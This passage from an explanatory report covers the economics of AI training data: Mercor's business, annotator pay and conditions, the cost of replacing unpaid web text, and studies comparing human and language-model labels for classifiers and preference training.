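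The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, criticised Mercor for these sales, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers.

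### Pay and working conditions

The best-known pay rates are at the top of the market. The first three rates in the table come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The lowest rate comes from estimates collected in Kandpal and Raffel's *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) and covers all kinds of annotation.

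| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer (advertised) | $400 |
| Condensed-matter physicist (advertised) | $170 |
| Software engineer (advertised) | up to $120 |
| Mercor contractors, average in late 2025 | $85 |
| Copywriter (advertised) | from $45 |
| Workers on Surge's platform | about $30 |
| Annotators worldwide, 2023 | $1 to $50 |

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are irregular. In late 2025 Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors. At $85 an hour, that averages about four hours a week each. This may be welcome extra money for a lawyer with a practice, but four hours a week at $30 or $45 an hour is not enough to live on.

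凤凰网 describes the experience of a former journalist who lost her marketing work to AI, calling her Katya because she feared retaliation. To work for Mercor, she had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours, and nobody told her which company the work was for. She enjoyed it and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped after two days and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

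One worker's account can't show how common this is. Mercor's managers describe the work more favourably. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president, told 硅星人Pro that highly qualified people were willing to do it to pay for their studies or earn extra income. Foody presents it as a new category of work. Both descriptions could be accurate for people with other sources of income, but they don't address the complaint about sudden cancellations.

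*Feeding the machine* reports that workers have also sued Surge and Scale in California over unpaid wages and misclassification, which means treating people as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees. Employees have stronger rights to overtime pay and other protections. The outcome could change the price of data, since a company that employed its annotators might have to pay them for waiting time and training.

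Data companies also hold a lot of information about their workers and customers. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, and about four terabytes of its data leaked. Mercor now faces a class action, and Meta suspended its work with the company. Mercor blames a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of software, and says it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis, argues that this is probably not the full explanation, because the malicious version was available for only about 40 minutes and copying so much data from so many systems would probably have taken days. But attackers can use a brief opening to gain lasting access, so the timing alone does not disprove Mercor's account.

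### What the unpaid text would cost

Experts' pay covers only the last stage of training. In the first stage, models learn from trillions of words that other people wrote, usually without payment from the developer. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to hire people to write that text from scratch:

cost = words ÷ 30 words a minute ÷ 60 × $3.85 an hour

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They used the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. At that wage, a trillion words, which would take 556 million hours to write, would cost $2.1 billion. They compared the results with estimates of what the models had cost to train, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. Writing the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training in every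 case, and usually no more than 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

The low wage and fast writing speed in the estimate are deliberate. Thirty words a minute is slow for typing but fast for writing, since it leaves no time for thinking, research or revision. By this formula, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. For carefully researched text, the true cost could be hundreds of times the estimate.

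Other assumptions raise the estimate. The calculation assumes that each developer pays for its whole dataset, though many models train on the same web pages. It also assumes that a developer who had to pay would buy just as much text. Kandpal and Raffel cite a finding that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, so a paying developer might buy a quarter as much. If ten developers also shared the bill, a cost of 10 to 1,000 times that of the training run would fall to between 0.25 and 25 times. The text would still be expensive for most models, but it would no longer cost more than training in every case.

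More importantly, this is a replacement cost, and nobody is proposing to replace the web's text. Most of the people who wrote it had other reasons and rewards, such as a salary, advertising income or the enjoyment of arguing. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should still pay these writers, because developers earn money from models that could not exist without the writers' work.

Kandpal and Raffel also set out the case against payment. A software engineer who learns a technique from a blog post and gets promoted for using it owes the blogger nothing, and training a model could be seen as the same kind of learning. Many developers also argue that training is fair use under American copyright law, a general question the courts have not settled. A duty to pay could also leave the field to the richest companies. Of the ten developers they examined, eight would have owed more than a tenth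 of their annual revenue, including three that would have owed more than all of it.

The comparison with the engineer is only partly convincing, because a model trained on every blog might put the blogger out of business, which one engineer doesn't do. But this objection is about competition and consent, and has little to do with how many hours the writing took. A paragraph that took a day to write may add nothing to a model already trained on a thousand like it. Kandpal and Raffel calculate how much labour developers obtain without paying for it, but their calculation can't determine what developers owe.

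Payment would also be hard to organise. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which would give writers a share of a model's revenue and spare small developers a large upfront bill. The 3.8-trillion-token web collection that Mohri and colleagues studied contains about 2.85 trillion words. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among those words, a blogger would receive 70 cents for a 2,000-word post. Finding the blogger might cost more, since most web pages don't name their author in a form that software can read. Paying more for useful text would be fairer, but existing methods for measuring each document's contribution are too slow or too inaccurate. So far the money has gone mainly to publishers and platforms that can negotiate for a whole archive, such as *The Atlantic* and Reddit.

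### Spending on people and on computing

Actual spending appears to differ greatly from the replacement cost. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and a projection that single training runs would soon cost $1 billion. If Mercor's five named developers had split the $559 million equally, each would have paid $112 million in half a year, or $224 million at an annual rate. The annual figure is several times the lower estimates for GPT-4, but less than a quarter of the projected $1 billion.

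The comparison is rough. The largest developers probably pay more than an equal share, and they also buy from Mercor's rivals and employ their own annotators. But they also spend heavily on experiments and on running models for users, which the cost of a training run excludes. Computing is therefore probably still the larger expense, though human data has become a substantial one. Even Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody, though that salary figure excludes what it pays contractors.

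Some people in the industry now make a version of the strong claim about datasets. An algorithm researcher told 硅星人Pro that models have become so large that proving the value of a new algorithm takes more time and money than it used to, while good new data produces results sooner. Unnamed sources said that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data. If these accounts are right, developers currently expect researchers to get results fastest by working on data, but this doesn't mean that algorithms and computing power have stopped mattering. Mercor, which would profit if leading laboratories believed they needed more data, estimates that they have obtained only 2% to 5% of what they need.

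## Language models in place of paid annotators

AI developers pay specialists hundreds of dollars for a single training task, but language models can now do simpler labelling for as little as a tenth of a cent per label. A user gives the model a comment or review to label, along with the instructions once written for crowdworkers. Researchers already extract labels from X-ray reports this way. Whether this ends the need for annotators depends on how well a system trained on these labels performs, and a few recent studies measured both that performance and the price of the labels.

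### Human and machine labels for TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. A language model first filtered out comments on other subjects, which left 25,974. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these for $416, and GPT-5.2 labelled all of them for $28. The crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 both judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if it did both.

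The researchers set aside 1,200 comments that several crowdworkers had voted on, mostly for testing, and trained four small language models on the rest. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for hostile comments and the F1 for all others.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
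| XLM-R | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| German BERT | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

With equal numbers of labels, human and machine labels gave almost equal results on three of the four classifiers. The full set of machine labels, over six times as large, beat the human labels on three classifiers, but the extra labels added only about one point on average and made German BERT worse.

Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the 3,800 human training labels at $316, or 8.3 cents each. The total is about 11 times GPT-5.2's bill, although GPT-5.2 labelled nearly seven times as many comments. GPT-5.2's labels cost 0.11 cents each, so each human label cost about 77 times as much. At GPT-5.2's rate, 3,800 labels would have cost about $4.

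The price per human label is somewhat inflated, because it is the whole bill divided by 5,000 comments, even though 1,200 of them took three or six judgements each. The crowdworkers made 8,150 judgements at 5.1 cents apiece, which comes to $194 for the training labels and $222 for the evaluation labels. A project that trained on GPT-5.2's labels would still need the human labels for evaluation, so it would pay about $250 instead of $416. This 40% saving is far smaller than the difference in price per label.

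### Where the price gap is wider or narrower

The cost gap is far wider for search engines, which need labels showing which passages help to answer a query. *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that paying people to judge 31 candidate passages for each of 491,007 queries would cost $1.37 million, at 9 cents a judgement. Qwen 2.5, an open model, did the work in 53 hours on eight rented chips, for $339. Nobody paid the $1.37 million, because the researchers used existing human labels from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries.

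On MS MARCO's own test, the system trained on human labels scored 38.6 and the one trained on machine labels scored 35.3. The score is an average over queries, with 100 points for a query if the first correct passage is ranked first, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on down to tenth place. The human-trained system had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels came from the same project. When GPT-4o-mini relabelled the results for 200 queries, the machine-trained system scored 87.5 and the human-trained one 83.7. The machine-trained system also did better on 12 of 14 other collections, which covered subjects from medicine to fact-checking. Its average across the 14 was 45.3, against 43.1 for the human-trained system, on a different ranking score.

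Human labels still helped as a second stage. Training on the machine labels first and then on a fifth of the human ones raised the MS MARCO score to 38.2, almost as good as using all the human labels alone, at an estimated cost of $274,000. Using all the human labels in the second stage gave the best result, 39.3. The order mattered, since mixing a fifth of the human labels into the machine ones from the start gave only 33.2, worse than using no human labels.

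At the other extreme, a leading model can cost nearly as much as people. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to label opinions in German restaurant reviews, with three people labelling each sentence for a total of £0.41, or about 55 cents. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents per sentence, twice as much as one crowdworker. That is over 300 times what GPT-5.2 cost per TikTok comment, because the Pro version costs far more per token and the estimate allows about 10,000 tokens per sentence, compared with roughly 400 per comment.

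They tested machine labels from Gemma 3, an open Google model, at an estimated cost of a quarter of a cent or less per sentence. They did not test GPT-5.2 Pro's labels. The table shows how well a version of Llama performed after fine-tuning on 1,000 sentences from each source.

| Who made the labels | Topic and opinion | Topic, opinion and exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
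| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| An expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

For the simpler task, a buyer could reasonably choose the cheapest source. For the harder one, which also required marking the words that named the topic, the expert's labels were about five points better than Gemma's. However, the expert had corrected existing labels, and labelling from scratch would have taken much longer.

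Human annotators' pay is a poor predictor of the quality of their work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, local students identified the meaning of "they" correctly 80.8% of the time. Crowdworkers did so about 69% of the time, whether or not they claimed expertise in English. The students were paid more, but there were only seven of them, so the difference could be due to pay or chance. Skill also varied widely among people on the same pay, and the best crowdworker scored 89.6%. The best of more than 40 model set-ups, which used the Chinese model Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one person, a student who scored 95.7%, did better.

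### Human and synthetic preferences on a fixed budget

All these tasks involve choosing labels by following instructions. Training a chatbot also requires preference data, such as the rankings that contractors made for InstructGPT. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked in *Human or Synthetic?* whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy these judgements from people or generate them.

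To make synthetic data, a small language model played a randomly chosen character, wrote a request and produced two answers. A larger model, Qwen3, compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the answer it chose most often won. Each pair cost 1.0 cents for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries of Reddit posts, nearly all of it spent on the comparisons.

The researchers estimated the price of human annotation at $1.30 per example. They based this on a 2022 project that had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for 39,000 to 45,000 examples, and chose the low end of the resulting range. That project had asked people to provoke harmful answers, which is a different task from comparing helpful ones. The researchers also applied the estimate to existing collections, regardless of their actual cost. Recalculating with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 did not change their conclusions.

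| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each model first learned to reproduce the preferred answers, then went through direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The error for each pair is

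error = −ln σ(0.1 × (g of the better answer − g of the worse answer))

where σ is the function from the reward model's formula and g is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since this stage began. At the start both values of g are zero and the error is 0.69. If the better answer becomes ten times as probable and the worse one half as probable, the error falls to 0.55.

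Another AI model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test requests with reference answers. A trained model's win rate is the share of its answers rated better than the reference answers.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on both tasks. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, perhaps because all the examples came from one small model and the later ones added little new information.

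Models trained on human data improved more slowly than those trained on synthetic data, but they kept improving. With $13,000 of data from HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, Llama and Qwen surpassed their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for its best synthetic result. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human examples, and took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover.

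Price can't fully explain the summary results. Qwen scored lower even with 12,000 human examples than with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 pairs. The synthetic examples may have suited the test better, and an AI judge may favour the writing style they teach. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two members of their own team on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the two agreed with each other, but a check this small could miss such a preference.

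Collections of human preferences also varied greatly in quality. Training on one from Stanford, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, left all three models with lower scores than before. Reddit users vote for jokes as well as for useful advice, so these human labels do not measure helpfulness.

Splitting $13,000 between the two sources did not help either. For helpfulness, 1% of the money buys more synthetic pairs than the other 99% buys from people. Llama's win rate on summaries with mixed data was 52% to 56%, lower than with either source alone. But the researchers trained on both kinds together, which had also failed for the search engine, and did not try the order that worked there, synthetic data first and then human data.

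### What the cheap labels leave for people to do

A classifier trained on a model's labels learns that model's mistakes. In a small group of TikTok comments about border control, GPT-5.2 found hostility more often than crowdworkers did, by 49 percentage points. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when wrong, with 11% to 30% of their errors made at over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviewed only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes.

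Asking the model to label the same example again does not reliably reveal such errors. On the harder restaurant task, Gemma's repeated labels matched one another about 90% of the time, while the students' labels matched only 50% of the time. Yet Gemma's labels were no better overall for training than the students' labels.

People can correct many of a model's labelling errors without labelling everything. In *ACT as Human* (2025), Lin, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, label six collections of images and text and then estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. Training on its labels alone lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points compared with human labels. They then replaced the most doubtful labels, 10% to 34% of each collection, with human ones and gave these more weight in training. This reduced the loss to less than two points on five of the six collections. On CIFAR-10,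 accuracy was 88.7% with human labels, 81.6% with GPT-4o's and 88.0% after the corrections. But they set the number of corrections equal to the number of GPT-4o's mistakes, which they knew only because the collections already had human labels. In a new project, someone would have to label a sample by hand to estimate that number.

People also have to define the task. In an early trial of the TikTok study, crowdworkers judging hostility with a single question agreed little more than chance would predict, so the researchers split the question in two. The same change raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the test labels from 77% to 84%. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the instructions classed "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone". Many people ignored this rule and chose the generic category, and their comments showed that the instructions were inconsistent. The models tended to follow the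 instructions as written, which raised their scores, but relying on them alone would have left the fault uncorrected.

Even the cheapest labels depend on earlier human work. The prompt given to Gemma contained 30 labelled examples, and the synthetic helpfulness conversations followed the format of a collection made by crowdworkers. The labelling models were trained on text that people wrote, and developers still pay contractors and experts to improve such models. A price of 0.11 cents per label can cover only a tiny part of that labour, because the developer spreads the cost over all its customers.
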